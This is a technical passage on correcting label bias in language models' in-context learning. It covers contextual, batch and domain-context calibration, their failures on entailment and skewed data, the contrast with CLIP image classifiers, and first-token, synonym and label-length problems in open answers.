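Calibration helped most on tasks with four or more classes. It did not help with entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The gain also depended on which content-free text was used. On film reviews with one example, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A", to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.4% with "the man."

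### Later corrections

For some tasks, "N/A" has content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, and the model favours "entailment". Dividing the model's predictions by this output then lowers the score for "entailment" on every real pair. Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, but it failed on the same task.

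Batch calibration instead uses the average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. It has the same weakness as the naive estimate that Zhu and colleagues criticised for images, because it is the same estimate. Suppose most reviews in a batch really are positive and the average output is (0.85, 0.15). Dividing by this average gives a review with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) scores of 0.94 and 1.33, so the answer becomes "Negative". This could reduce accuracy considerably on very uneven data, such as the Amazon reviews on which OTTER gained mostly from knowing the class shares. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) treats batch calibration as a way to locate a bias, not as a fix for practical use.

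Many systems choose new examples for every query, and each new prompt has its own bias. According to *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), estimating the bias for every prompt can take too much computation, while ignoring how it changes between prompts makes the correction less accurate.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that most corrections only adjust the label prior, which is not enough when a model keeps making the same mistakes, especially in tasks with many classes. It proposes learning a more flexible correction.

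Larger models and models trained to follow instructions show less label bias, but a substantial amount remains even after correction, according to a 2024 study by Reif and Schwartz cited in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025). In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model grading other models' answers accepted far too many when most of the examples in its prompt showed accepted answers. Examples skewed equally towards rejection had little effect, apparently because they offset the model's existing leniency, so a balanced set of examples doesn't guarantee balanced judgements.

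### Where the comparison with image classes breaks down

Much of what holds for images also holds for text. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of frequency, average accuracy follows frequency more closely than accuracy on single cases does, and the same things are rare in different collections. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for trivia questions across five text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections.

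A language model learns the probability of the next word, which rightly depends on how common the word is, so a well-trained model can be expected to show common token bias in its scores for label words. An ideal CLIP model's scores do not depend on how common a text is. Contextual calibration divides the language model's probability by its output for a content-free input, which gives a ratio like the one CLIP learns.

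For an open question such as "Where was Dante born?", nobody can list every possible answer or say what share each should have. For open answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token (a word or a piece of one). The first token may not identify the answer, however. Liu and colleagues note that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both begin with the token "Ant" in the model they studied.

Several wordings of one answer can also compete with each other. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for Dante's birthplace:

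| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rome | 0.30 |
| Florence | 0.25 |
| Firenze | 0.15 |
| City of Florence | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.20 |

"Rome" is the most probable wording, although the three names for Florence have a combined probability of 0.50. An image classifier with one name per class avoids this problem because "otter" doesn't lose probability to synonyms that aren't on its list of class names.

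Dividing by a content-free output can sometimes repair the split. If a wording always takes the same share s of its answer's probability, that share appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

(s · P(answer | question)) / (s · P(answer | content-free question)) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | content-free question).

The correction fails when the share depends on the question. For example, "Firenze" is more likely after a question about Italian history than after "Where was N/A born?"

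Label length also distorts the comparison between answers, because a wording's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models can favour a class because of the length of its label, and corrects this by calibrating the probability of the whole label instead of the first token. A user who knows the possible wordings of each answer can also add up their probabilities before comparing answers.
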